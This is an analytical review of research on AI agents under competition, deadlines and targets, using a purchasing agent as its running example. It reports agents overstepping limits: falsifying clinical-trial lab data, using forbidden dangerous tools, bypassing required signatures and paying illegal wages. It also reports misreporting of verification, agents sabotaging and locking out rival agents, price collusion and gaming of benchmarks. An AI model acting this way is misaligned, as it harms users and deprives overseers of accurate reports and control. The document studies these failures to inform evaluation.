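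Even if trailing players did reliably play Unsafe more often, fear of losing might not be the reason. Setbacks strike only winners, so a player too far behind to catch up can play Unsafe without risk and earn more each round. Real agents seldom have this protection. For example, a purchasing agent that has lost five deals in a row still loses $4,000 if it buys laptops that don't exist.

All the pairs competed under the same rules, so we can't tell from this experiment how often people would have chosen Unsafe without a rival. Some surely would have, since an Unsafe move pays more in every round even without counting the prize. The urn and tile experiments give much better evidence that having a rival changes behaviour.

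### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse*, by Phu-Hoa Pham and colleagues, tested seven language models in the two-player race, each playing against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, compared with 56% for the human players in the earlier experiment. The three Gemini models all chose Unsafe more often than the humans, from 73% of the time for Gemini-3-Flash to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

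These averages conceal very different responses to risk. Over whole races, with only ten races per model at each level, Unsafe rates were:

| Model | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

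Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply to risk, playing Unsafe almost every time when the risk was low and almost never when it was high, so its average of 33% describes hardly any of its races. GPT-5-nano played Safe most of the time even at 10% risk, where always playing Unsafe against a Safe rival would nearly double its payoff. It may have been avoiding the word "Unsafe" rather than weighing the risk. If so, its low Unsafe rate is weak evidence that it would keep running a seller lookup that nobody had labelled as a safety check.

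GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average but had little else in common with people. Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model on each group's choices and measured how much each piece of information contributed to its predictions. The rival's last move accounted for 48% of the total for people and 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Sonnet 5 was near the human figure, at 51%. Opus 5's figure of 43% is misleading because both copies played Unsafe at low risk and Safe at high risk, so the rival's last move reflected the risk level.

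People also varied far more than the models. When Pham and colleagues grouped all the races by their sequence of moves, human players appeared in all eleven groups. Every Opus 5 sequence fell into two groups, and 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. Some people will probably stay careful whatever the others do. If most operators in a market use the same model, there may be no such careful minority, and their agents could all drop a check under the same conditions.

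### Rank, group size and instructions

Two of the models played in races with three to five players. Without special instructions, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 20% of the time as leader or joint leader, 30% in the middle and 33% in last place, which fits the idea that falling behind leads to risk-taking. The corresponding figures for GPT-5.4-nano were 84%, 85% and 87%, so its position hardly mattered.

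The pattern for GPT-5-nano reversed when the prompt described the company's executive as willing to take risks. With the strongest descriptions, leaders played Unsafe 63% of the time and players in last place did so 50% of the time. Pham and colleagues suspect that the leaders were ahead because they had played Unsafe, which moves a company faster, and not that being ahead led them to play Unsafe.

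Adding players had no consistent effect either. GPT-5-nano's Unsafe rate was 16% with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano's stayed between 84% and 87%. This is a weak test of the developer-race models, which give reasons to expect more risk with more players. Each extra player also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt, and there was no matching two-player condition.

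The prompt's description of the executive affected Unsafe play far more than rank or group size did. Changing the description from the most cautious to the most daring raised Unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If skipping a lookup is anything like choosing Unsafe, describing a purchasing agent as a bold dealmaker may lead it to skip more checks than facing a competitor would.

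### Whether the models understood the race

A model can take a risk in order to catch up only if it can work out where a move would leave it. Pham and colleagues tested whether one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could do this. They asked it 41 questions about the race in various forms and collected 685 answers.

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Look up the payoff for one round | 100.0% |
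| Recall a rule | 97.4% |
| Work out the final result | 53.3% |
| Reconstruct the current state of the race | 37.0% |
| Update the state after a move | 22.2% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 16.7% |

So the model could state that an Unsafe move is worth 1.5 steps but usually couldn't work out how a move would change the standings. Its moves could still look strategic. Each player receives the current standings before every round, so a model can respond to being behind without working out what an Unsafe move would achieve. Its Unsafe rate would then measure how it responds to a certain kind of prompt, and calling it a strategy would imply a calculation the model probably can't do.

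Changing how the game is presented supports this reading. In one test, the researchers told the race as several stories and replaced the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q. Changing the story shifted the Unsafe rate by up to 34 percentage points when P stood for Safe but not at all when Q did, although the rules and payoffs were the same. In a separate comprehension test for this version, only 12.5% of the answers about updating the state were correct.

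However, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct isn't one of the seven models compared with people. Larger and newer models can very likely add up steps and multiply by a risk, and Opus 5's sharp response to risk suggests that it considered the stakes. But the audit doesn't establish this for any of the seven. Their results can therefore support claims about how often they chose Unsafe, but not yet about why.

The same difficulty would arise with a purchasing agent that looked up fewer sellers after losing several deals. It might have judged that a lookup was no longer worth the delay, or it might have reacted to a phrase such as "lost to a competitor" in its records. An experimenter could find out by changing the wording and the rivals' speed one at a time.

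## Benchmarks of agents under deadlines and targets

In the race experiments, players had real opponents but nothing to check. Benchmarks for AI agents give the agent a concrete job with files and tools, but no rival. The pressure to break the rules comes instead from a deadline, a target or an order to keep going.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) has an agent recruit patients for a clinical trial. The agent must invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to keep the trial from being cancelled. A screening program admits patients whose lab result is 10.0 or lower, and only 30 of the 55 patients in the database qualify. The other 25 all have a result of 10.5. The agent can invite 30 patients and miss the target, or use its access to the files to change the results. One model, Minimax-M2.7, treated the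 25 results as probable data entry errors and overwrote them all.

In most of these benchmarks, the testers block the honest route or make it fall short, leave a forbidden one open, and record which one the agent takes. To detect this, they may use a program that looks for a forbidden action or a language model that reads the log and judges it.

The recruiting agent ran the screening, got an unfavorable result and falsified the data, which is closer to overriding a check than skipping one. Many of the violations in these benchmarks are similar, so the violation rates are at best a rough guide to how often agents would skip a check.

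### A safe tool that always fails

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) gives an agent two tools that are both supposed to complete its task. One is safe, and the other uses a dangerous capability in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security or self-proliferation (an AI copying itself or gathering resources, for example). The instructions warn the agent not to use the dangerous tool and describe the harm it would do. However, the safe tool always returns an error, and the agent learns that the fault is in the system behind the tool, not in its request. The agent can keep trying the safe tool, give up or use the dangerous one.

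If the agent hasn't used the forbidden tool after up to twelve turns, it receives a message that increases the pressure. The later of these twelve messages come from more senior people. Each run uses one of six kinds of pressure: time, money, scarce resources, threats to the agent, offers of power, and hints that nobody is watching. In the messages about time, the deadline shrinks from more than six months to less than an hour. Combining 979 scenarios with the six kinds of pressure gives 5,874 tasks.

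Sehwag and colleagues count a run as misuse if the agent uses the forbidden tool at any point. Half of the twelve models they tested appear here, with the average for all twelve:

| Model | No pressure | Up to full pressure | Up to full pressure, tool renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
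| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of twelve models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

All six kinds of pressure increased misuse, even though the models answered more than 99% of the time that they weren't allowed to use the forbidden tool. A model's general ability, as measured by its score on a popular leaderboard, had almost no correlation with its rate of misuse.

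The last column shows the results when the forbidden tool had a harmless name. For example, Sehwag and colleagues renamed "force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access" to "enable_direct_log_access_mode". The tool did the same thing and the warnings were just as explicit, but o4-mini's misuse almost quadrupled. GPT-5-nano may likewise have avoided Unsafe moves in the race game because of the word "Unsafe".

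The messages may have caused only part of the increase from 18.6% to 46.9%. In a run that reaches full pressure, the agent has up to 156 turns with a broken tool, compared with 12 when there is no pressure, and some agents might have switched tools after enough errors even without a message. But much of the misuse came immediately after a message, including more than 90% of GPT-4o's.

### Targets that agents can't reach honestly

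Li and colleagues wrote 40 scenarios like the clinical trial, almost half of them in healthcare. They tested twelve models, most released in 2026, and a panel of language models judged whether each run contained an intentional violation. Violation rates ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok-4.20, and nine models broke a rule in at least a quarter of their runs.

Each scenario has two versions. In one, the user orders the agent to reach the target. In the other, the user only mentions a benefit of reaching it, such as a good chance that a journal will accept a paper. On average, the models broke rules in 33.5% of runs with the order and 29.2% without it, so the order made little difference. Both versions have a target, so we can't tell from the results how many of the violations the target caused.

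In one pair of scenarios, the setting made far more difference. Agents analysing data for a journal submission broke the rules in 66.7% of runs, compared with 4.5% for agents doing almost the same analysis for a grant renewal. A purchasing agent that behaves well in one marketplace might therefore behave badly in another.

Newer models aren't reliably safer either. Li and colleagues ran earlier models from nine product families on the same scenarios. The violation rate fell in five families and rose in four, but the only statistically significant changes were increases, from 40.0% to 62.8% for Grok and from 6.3% to 21.2% for GPT. Violations became less severe on average in three other families.

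*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) includes a control for the effect of the target. Its benchmark, EconSafeBench, gives agents jobs such as managing a portfolio, setting wages or pricing goods on a platform, with rules based on real regulations. The main test has 828 standalone cases, in which the pressure to break a rule comes from the user, from another character such as a manager, or only from the agent's own performance objective. When nobody asked for a violation, the eight models still committed violations in 10.1% (GLM-5) to 29.5% (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) of the actions they took. These included deception, discrimination, misuse of private data and broken limits.

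The limit on how much of a portfolio can go into a risky asset is the most relevant of these rules, because comparing an order with a limit is a safety check. When given only a target for returns, two models broke the limit 92% and 94% of the time. When the user openly asked them to break it, none of the eight models did. Perhaps an open request makes a model notice that the request is wrong. If so, an operator who tests an agent by telling it to exceed a limit could get a falsely reassuring result. However, the benchmark records the order but not whether the agent first compared it with the limit.

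In a longer test, agents worked through 30 periods and could remember earlier ones. Each run had a matching control in which the target never changed, while in the main run it became harder to reach every ten periods. The average violation rates were:

| Periods | Portfolio, harder targets | Wages, harder targets | Both jobs, fixed target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11–20 | 87.5% | 0% | 0% |
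| 21–30 | 84.0% | 43.8% | 0% |

Only the target differed between the runs, which is good evidence that the target caused the violations. But the violations began only when the agent could no longer reach the target legally. In the wage task, the target became stricter after period 10 but could apparently still be reached legally, and all eight models kept to the law. After period 20, the target fell to 2,200 yuan, below the minimum wage of 2,320, and five of the models then paid illegal wages at least some of the time.

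### Long tasks and orders to keep going

Jiang and Tang first looked for pressure that arises without anyone stating it. They added rules to TravelPlanner, an existing benchmark in which agents plan trips, to make it resemble real work. In one variant, the task took more than fifty steps instead of the usual ten to twenty, and the agent got no feedback or help. In the other, tools sometimes failed temporarily, returned partial results or formatted them inconsistently. Agents followed fewer rules in both variants, and compliance fell more for explicit requirements, such as a budget, than for common-sense ones.

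An agent that skips the seller lookup after sixty steps might have forgotten it rather than decided to break the rules. If so, it would skip the lookup with or without a rival. Experiments that compare the two conditions therefore need tasks of equal length, because a competitor that prolongs a negotiation could reduce checking just by adding steps.

In their main experiment, Jiang and Tang did add pressure, by combining a strict rule with a goal that conflicts with it. For example, an agent must get a traveller to Tokyo by nine in the morning without using a plane, and no train arrives in time. They measured the share of applicable rules that the agent followed at each step:

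| Model | Low pressure | High pressure | High pressure, with isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.6% | 32.2% | Not reported |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.8% | 32.8% | 35.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 43.1% | 39.7% | Not reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% | 46.8% | 55.8% |
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 54.5% | 56.1% |

Jiang and Tang conclude that better reasoning speeds up the decline in rule-following, because capable models construct arguments for breaking the rules. Rule-following did fall most in Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, but even under high pressure, both followed a larger share of the rules than any of the other three models did under low pressure. Jiang and Tang also argue that agents give up safety to succeed. This fits GPT-4o and, to a small extent, Llama-3-70B. GPT-4o reached its goal 60.9% of the time under low pressure and 69.0% under high pressure. Under high pressure, the other three models followed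 fewer rules and also succeeded less often.

The last column shows results with pressure isolation, the remedy that Jiang and Tang propose. It keeps the part of the agent that makes decisions from directly seeing the urgent messages and failing tools. This helped Gemini 2.5 Pro considerably and the other two models only a little. Repeating the rules prominently in the instructions raised Qwen3-32B's share under high pressure to 40.9%, more than isolation did, but slightly lowered GPT-4o's. Telling the agent to criticise its own plan made little difference to either model. A separate program that checked each plan before the agent acted improved results by only 3.2% in preliminary tests.

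In a purchasing agent, isolation could mean hiding reports of lost deals from the part that decides whether to look up a seller. This would keep the agent from reacting to a phrase such as "lost to a competitor", but also from judging when a lookup is no longer worth the delay.

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studies a more ordinary source of pressure, the instruction to keep working until the task is done. Operators often give this instruction because it makes agents more useful. The benchmark simulates seven organisations with staff directories, documents and chat. In one kind of task, a finance procedure requires two signatures on a payment, but the payment tool shows that one is missing, and the person who could sign is away. The agent can finish only by breaking the rule, often by using an emergency option meant for other situations.

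Twelve open models did the same tasks with and without the pressure to continue, which included up to six reminders when the agent stopped early. They broke rules found in the organisation's documents 32.2% of the time without the pressure and 43.6% of the time with it. The increase was largest, at 22.3 percentage points, in tasks where the agent could push a change through without the required approval or review. Rates under pressure differed widely between models, with GLM 5.3 breaking the rules 1.0% of the time and gpt-oss-120b 89.7%.

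In 98.3% of these violations under pressure, the agent had opened the part of the document containing the rule before it first used a work tool. When the user stated the same rule in the instructions, agents broke it much less often, at rates of 4.7% without the pressure and 8.5% with it. An operator who wants a purchasing agent to look up sellers should probably say so in the instructions rather than only in a policy document.

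Lee and colleagues also ran a control that PropensityBench lacked. When an agent stopped, it received an automated notice that didn't tell it to continue. In 23 of 24 comparisons, violations didn't differ significantly from those of agents that received no notice. Sending an agent back to a blocked task therefore seems to have little effect on violations without an instruction to finish it. This makes it more likely that the content of the messages mattered in PropensityBench too, although its agents had many more turns.

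An agent that pays without the second signature hasn't quite skipped a check, because it couldn't get the signature before the task ended. In a race, the agent can run the check but has to decide whether it is worth the time.

### Whether agents run their checks

Logs show whether coding agents check their work, because they record every test the agents run. When they have no rival, agents seem to check a lot. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved every version of the code that agents produced while fixing bugs, and later ran the benchmark's hidden tests on each one. Agents usually kept working long after they had a correct fix. They spent 48% to 63% of the remaining steps on verification, such as running tests, writing new ones or building the program. This verification may still have been useful, because the agents couldn't see the hidden tests and didn't know that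 the fix was correct.

Their figures also allow a rough estimate of what an agent would gain and lose by submitting its first attempt. The steps below are medians, and the percentages cover only runs in which the agent had a correct fix at some point:

| Model and tasks | Step of first attempt | Step at which agent stops | First attempt correct | Final version correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, Python | 30 | 48 | 82% | 99% |
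| Qwen3-Coder, nine languages | 34 | 54 | 66% | 92% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Python | 36 | 95 | 70% | 95% |
| Laguna-XS.2, nine languages | 45 | 108 | 48% | 92% |

Submitting the first attempt would save between 37% and 62% of the steps, but would lose between 17 and 44 correct fixes per hundred of these runs. Under the break-even rule, an agent should submit its first attempt if the chance that a rival finishes during the remaining steps is above a certain threshold. If a wrong fix carries no penalty and a rival that finishes first takes the whole reward, this threshold is about 17% for Qwen3-Coder on the Python tasks and about 48% for Laguna-XS.2 on the tasks in nine languages. A penalty for wrong fixes would raise both thresholds. These figures treat all the work after the first attempt as one long check, although it also includes corrections and other changes.

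Continuing to work isn't always safer. In 1% to 8% of runs that had reached a correct fix, later changes broke the fix and the agent submitted a faulty version. An agent under competitive pressure would avoid some of these mistakes by stopping earlier.

The verification figures are shares of steps, so they don't show how many runs contained no check at all. *ExecCritic* (2026) points out that an agent can submit a fix without running anything. To prevent this, it has a separate agent write the test and the surrounding program run it, so the agent that wrote the fix doesn't decide whether to run a check.

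Agents can also report checks they didn't make. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes an audit of coding agents that said they had verified their work. An AI assistant searched the records for a relevant check made after the agent's last change to the code. It found 27 cases without adequate support, 14 in one arm of the experiment and 13 in the other. The assistant had seen the overall results beforehand, so this wasn't an independent review.

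Missing checks are also a recognised cause of failure in teams of agents. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied seven systems on more than 200 tasks with six expert annotators, and sorted the failures into 14 types. Three types concern the end of a task. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) uses the same classification and reports that 6.2% of failures were stopping too early, 8.2% were missing or incomplete verification, and 9.1% were incorrect verification. These figures may come from the original study's data rather than a new measurement.

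Incorrect verification is about as common in these figures as missing or incomplete verification. A hurried agent could keep running its checks but read the results carelessly, as Frey's competing players did with their urns. A count of checks wouldn't reveal this. These agents worked as partners, so the figures don't show whether having a rival makes either fault more common.

### From a deadline to a rival

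None of these benchmarks varies only whether a rival is present and records whether the agent runs its safety checks. PropensityBench mentions competition in its messages about money, which describe a loss of market share that grows from 1–3% to more than 90%. But the messages combine this loss with four other financial problems, such as falling revenue and rising costs. No competitor acts in the simulation, and the agent can't lose anything to one.

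Results about deadlines are still relevant, because a rival creates a deadline if the agent knows when the rival will act. Usually the agent doesn't know, so a check lowers its chance of success without ruling it out. In the break-even example with one rival, an agent that checks first still beats the rival 90% of the time. In most of these benchmarks, however, an agent that follows the rules is certain to fail. The wage experiment suggests that this difference matters a great deal, because violations began only when the target became impossible. Benchmark rates could therefore greatly overstate how often agents would drop a check because of a single rival.

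They could also understate it. The benchmarks forbid the shortcut, and PropensityBench describes the harm it would do, but many real checks are optional, so an agent can skip them without breaking a rule. The models in Lee and colleagues' study obeyed a rule much less often when it appeared only in a document than when the user stated it, so they might skip a check that nobody required even more often.

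The pressure in these tests is also mostly verbal. A message in PropensityBench can give the agent less than an hour, but no timer runs while it works, so it could take extra time to check without missing the deadline. Most of the tests don't let an agent learn from losing, either. In Markant and colleagues' experiments, people drew fewer times after a partner had beaten them. An agent that remembers its lost deals might do the same, but a benchmark that starts afresh with every task can't detect this.

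Existing tools could directly test whether competition makes agents check their work less. Two coding agents could work on the same bug, with a reward only for the first correct fix, while copies of them worked alone. Other copies could also work alone, but in runs that ended at random moments. Cim and colleagues' method already counts verification steps, so experimenters could compare how much the agents checked in each condition.

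## Agents in simulated markets and shared systems

In simulated markets and shared computer systems, unlike in most benchmarks, agents act at the same time as each other, so researchers can see whether the rules reward speed over care. These experiments seldom include an optional safety check, but they show what an agent might gain by skipping one. They also show how rival agents treat each other, not only whether they hurry.

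### The first offer wins

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which buyers' agents order from sellers' agents. A buyer's agent might have to find a restaurant that serves crispy flautas and has live music. It searches a directory, writes to some of the restaurants, receives offers and pays for one. In another version, the customers hire contractors. The larger markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

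The customer's benefit from a purchase is

V × F − P

where P is the price and V is the value of getting everything the customer asked for. F is 1 if the purchase includes all of it and 0 if anything is missing. An agent that pays a restaurant without live music therefore loses the whole price, so asking about the music first works as a check. The formula has no term for time, so taking longer to ask doesn't reduce the benefit.

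The agents gathered some information but seldom waited to compare offers. Models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than a simple rule that picks the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes. But in some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took the first offer they received. The preference for first offers was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors. It took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times, although in this case it was only 4.5 times.

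These percentages could come from as few as fifteen purchases each. The test may also make the agents look more careless than they were. Bansal and colleagues used identical businesses to test whether agents prefer the top of a list. If the businesses in the timing test were also identical, an agent lost nothing by taking the first offer, though it couldn't have known that without waiting. The result shows that agents stop looking early, but the test didn't measure how much better a later offer would have to be to make them wait.

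The buyers' agents put competitive pressure on sellers by choosing hastily, though competition doesn't explain their haste, because they weren't racing each other for a meal. Suppose a seller's agent can check that it has the goods before making an offer, but the check makes its offer arrive third instead of first. Even with GPT-4.1's mild preference for first offers, checking cuts its chance of a sale from 60% to 13.3%. If a sound sale is worth 100 and the chance of a fault is 2%, as in the break-even example, the check is worthwhile only if a fault costs the seller more than about 3,800. If buyers always take the first offer, the threshold rises to 4,900, the point at which unchecked offers lose money on average.

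Bansal and colleagues warn that sellers could enter an arms race over response speed. Their experiments don't show one, because agents in these markets didn't have to adapt to past sales.

The habit of taking early offers may also explain why longer lists of search results hurt buyers. When agents saw 100 results instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an agent that contacts more unsuitable businesses is more likely to get a poor offer early and accept it. However, most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they saw, so some models probably just chose worse ones.

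### Whether newer models still do it

The models in that test date from 2025 or earlier. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) had 28 models choose between real New York hotels and swapped the order of the hotels to see whether the choice changed. Five models, all open and with at most 8 billion parameters, picked the hotel listed first between 88% and 100% of the time. The choices of GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 depended strongly on price and quality.

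But PriceBench shows all the hotels at once, and a model that reads a whole list carefully can still pay the first seller that replies. In Bansal and colleagues' market, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no preference for the top of the search results but strongly preferred the first offer they received.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, did find that AI shoppers favour the option they see first. They too presented the options together, and many of their models are older, such as GPT-4o. They also point out that averaging over both orders can hide this preference, because a model that always picks the first option then chooses each product half the time and looks indifferent.

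The most relevant recent evidence on timing comes from *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), which simulated an auction where buyers and sellers both post offers. The opening offer influenced later ones, even those from the other side of the market, which had no need to match it. Agents based on a Gemini model readily accepted small profits, while those based on a GPT model held out for more instead of taking the first profitable trade.

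*The Evolution of Digital Search* (2026), from the Magentic Marketplace team, restates that project's finding without new measurements. None of these studies repeats the original test of arrival order on a 2026 model, so nobody has shown that newer models are no longer influenced by it.

A marketplace could make the question less important by holding all offers until a set time and then showing them together. A seller would have until the deadline to check its stock and would gain nothing by answering sooner. PriceBench suggests this would work best with the more capable models.

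### Trading accuracy for speed

Kang and colleagues built two tests in which delay reduces an agent's reward. HFTBench is a simulated stock exchange where slower agents get worse prices. In StreetFighter, two agents control characters in a fighting video game that doesn't pause while they decide, so a slow agent reacts to positions that have already changed.

An operator can make an agent faster by using a smaller model or lower precision. Lower precision means storing the model's parameters, the numbers that largely make it up, in 8 or 4 bits each instead of 16, which also makes the model cruder. Kang and colleagues started with 8-bit models and converted a growing share of the models' layers to 4 bits. The trading model had 14 billion parameters. The fighting model had 3 billion and fought a slower, 16-bit copy of itself.

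| Share of layers at 4 bits | Trading: response time | Trading: daily return | Fighting: response time | Fighting: matches won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 801 ms | 23.14% | 222 ms | 72.5% |
| 20% | 713 ms | 26.52% | 207 ms | 77.5% |
| 30% | Not reported | Not reported | 200 ms | 80.0% |
| 40% | 623 ms | 12.93% | 192 ms | 62.5% |
| 60% | 558 ms | 0% | 178 ms | 12.5% |
| 80% | 503 ms | 0% | 153 ms | 0% |

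In both tests, performance peaked at an intermediate speed and then collapsed. Speed helped the trading model at first, as its 16-bit version took 1,302 milliseconds to respond and returned only 17.20%. But by the time 60% of its layers were at 4 bits, its output was useless. Smaller versions, with 7 billion parameters, responded in 386 to 619 milliseconds but lost between 3% and 13% in a day.

The collapse is better established than the exact position of the peak. Each win rate comes from 40 matches, so the rise from 72.5% to 80% is three extra wins. The returns come from one day's prices for two stocks. In the fighting game, responding in less than about 200 milliseconds brings no benefit because a character's move takes that long to finish, so compression beyond that point only makes the decisions worse.

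What these agents trade away is decision quality, not a separate safety check, so an operator who counted seller lookups would notice nothing.

Many other simulations of trading agents may be unable to show how much money agents lose through delay. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 studies that tested such agents in backtests, simulations or live markets, and found that only 47 reported how the agents' orders were executed.

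### Models that reason before they act

Reasoning at length is closer to a safety check than numerical precision is, because an operator can often choose to do without it. Some models come in two versions, one that writes out long reasoning before it answers and one that answers directly. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scaling*, had models command identical armies against each other in a war game, either taking turns or in real time. The share of matches won was:

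| Model | Taking turns | Real time |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2, reasons first | 100% | 21.0% |
| Kimi-K2, answers directly | 14.3% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasons first | 50.0% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, answers directly | 23.1% | 72.8% |
| GLM-4.6 | 71.4% | 75.0% |

The opponents differed between the two modes, so the fairest comparison is between two versions of a model in the same column. For both Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-30B, the version that reasons first won more often than the other version when the game waited and less often when it didn't.

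The direct version of Qwen3-30B took 492 actions per game, compared with 95 for the reasoning version. About 31% of the direct version's commands failed, compared with 19% for the reasoning version, but it still completed more than four times as many valid ones. A failed command in this game seems to do little harm beyond the time it takes, but a purchasing agent that made mistakes at that rate could lose $4,000 with each one.

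Li and colleagues say GLM-4.6 did well in both modes partly because it ran on fast servers. An operator who can afford faster hardware may therefore not have to choose between reasoning and speed.

A slow model can also win if it is good enough. In *OmniGameArena* (2026), GPT-5.5 had the highest win rate, 60%, even when the game clock ran while it decided. It took about 16 seconds per decision, while the other models took 4 to 7. In *ROAR*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that delay hurt the stronger models in a multiplayer shooting game and could narrow their lead without necessarily removing it.

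Slow reasoning can also happen before the race starts. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this in games with a running clock but no competing model. GPT-6.1-sol, which takes about 19 seconds to respond, beat the much faster Jev in five of six games when the game paused for each response. When the game kept running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51.

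Pan and colleagues then had GPT-6.1-sol study Jev's failures between games, test corrections and write instructions for Jev. Jev's average rose to 24.19, although it never consulted the slower model during play. A reseller could similarly vet likely sellers overnight, so its purchasing agent only has to check a short list when a lot appears. This wouldn't help with a previously unknown seller.

### A flooded queue

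In Anthropic's job-queue experiment, the agents all wasted effort by hurrying. They had no other way to coordinate, so they wrote programs that requested a place in the queue 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,500 requests.

Each agent had a reason to ask more often than the others, but the extra requests added no capacity. The same 117 jobs could presumably have gone through with a tiny fraction of the requests. Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents agree on rules might prevent this, although it expects the result to depend on the agents' instructions and the model.

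Agents built on the same model may also escalate together, since copies of a model played similarly in the Safe/Unsafe race. Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could talk to one another. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

### Three agents and one server

Anthropic also gave three copies of the same model incompatible orders. Each had to rewrite the same software on a shared server in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. Anthropic ran this 120 times for each model and watched the agents for four hours.

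With every model, the agents soon assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them. They sabotaged each other's work, shut each other out of the server and disguised what they were doing. Some conflicts ended by force, when one agent locked out the others. Others ended when all but one agent gave up, or when all three accepted a truce. Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of runs with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

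These agents may have skipped a check because of a rival. Before retaliating, they could have tried to find out who was changing the software and why. The situation discouraged this, because an agent that stopped to ask might lose its access in the meantime. But Anthropic doesn't report how often agents investigated first, and there is no matching run with a single agent, which would have had nobody to retaliate against.

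Some agents did consider the harm they might do. In its reasoning, one agent based on Mythos Preview, an earlier model, described revoking the others' access as "potentially harmful to real colleagues". It weighed this against an endless conflict that would leave the server unusable. Either outcome would have harmed people who depended on the server.

The 98% figure measures only how the conflicts ended. In some runs with Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out, then reversed this and negotiated. Anthropic doesn't say whether it trained Mythos 5 to cooperate, so the result is weak evidence that more capable models will generally make peace.

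A truce can also leave users without what they asked for. In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents held a contest to see whose version of the software performed best, and the losers abandoned the work their users had requested. In one of these runs, the agent working in Rust, a language known for its speed, looked for performance measures that would seem neutral but probably favour its own version.

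### Agents that agree not to compete

Competing agents can also collude at the expense of outsiders. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a pricing game where all of them paid the same wholesale price and each was supposed to maximise its own profit. In theory, sellers of identical goods undercut each other until the price is close to what they paid. When these agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round.

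After Anthropic removed the direct channels, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public listings board. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but it is weaker evidence than an explicit agreement because ordinary competition also pushes identical sellers towards the same price. Anthropic doesn't give the important figure, which is how far the shared price was above the wholesale price.

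Collusion could relieve the pressure to skip checks, since a seller that doesn't fear its rivals can take its time. In the two-agent game, an agreement to check would raise each agent's payoff from 39 to 49. But such an agreement is harder to enforce than one on prices, because an agent can see on a listings board that a rival has undercut it but not whether the rival looked up a seller before buying. An agent that secretly skipped the lookup would earn 78 until it was caught. To make the agreement last, resellers would need a way to see each other's lookups, such as a log kept by the marketplace.

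## Agents that modify themselves

A log of seller lookups can show that an agent checks sellers now, but an agent that can edit its own instructions may later remove the lookup. A check on self-modification is evidence, gathered before an agent adopts a change to itself, that the change keeps the properties its operator wants. Suppose the purchasing agent proposes buying without a lookup from any seller with more than 100 good reviews. Its operator could first replay last year's purchases under that rule, including known frauds, to see whether the agent would have paid any of the fraudsters. Like the lookup, the replay takes time and money.

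### Proof before every change

The strictest check of this kind is in a theoretical design. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that making the rewrite now yields more expected reward than leaving the code alone. Leaving the code alone includes the option of finding a better rewrite later, so the program doesn't simply take the first improvement it finds. One part of the program deals with the outside world while another searches for a rewrite and its proof.

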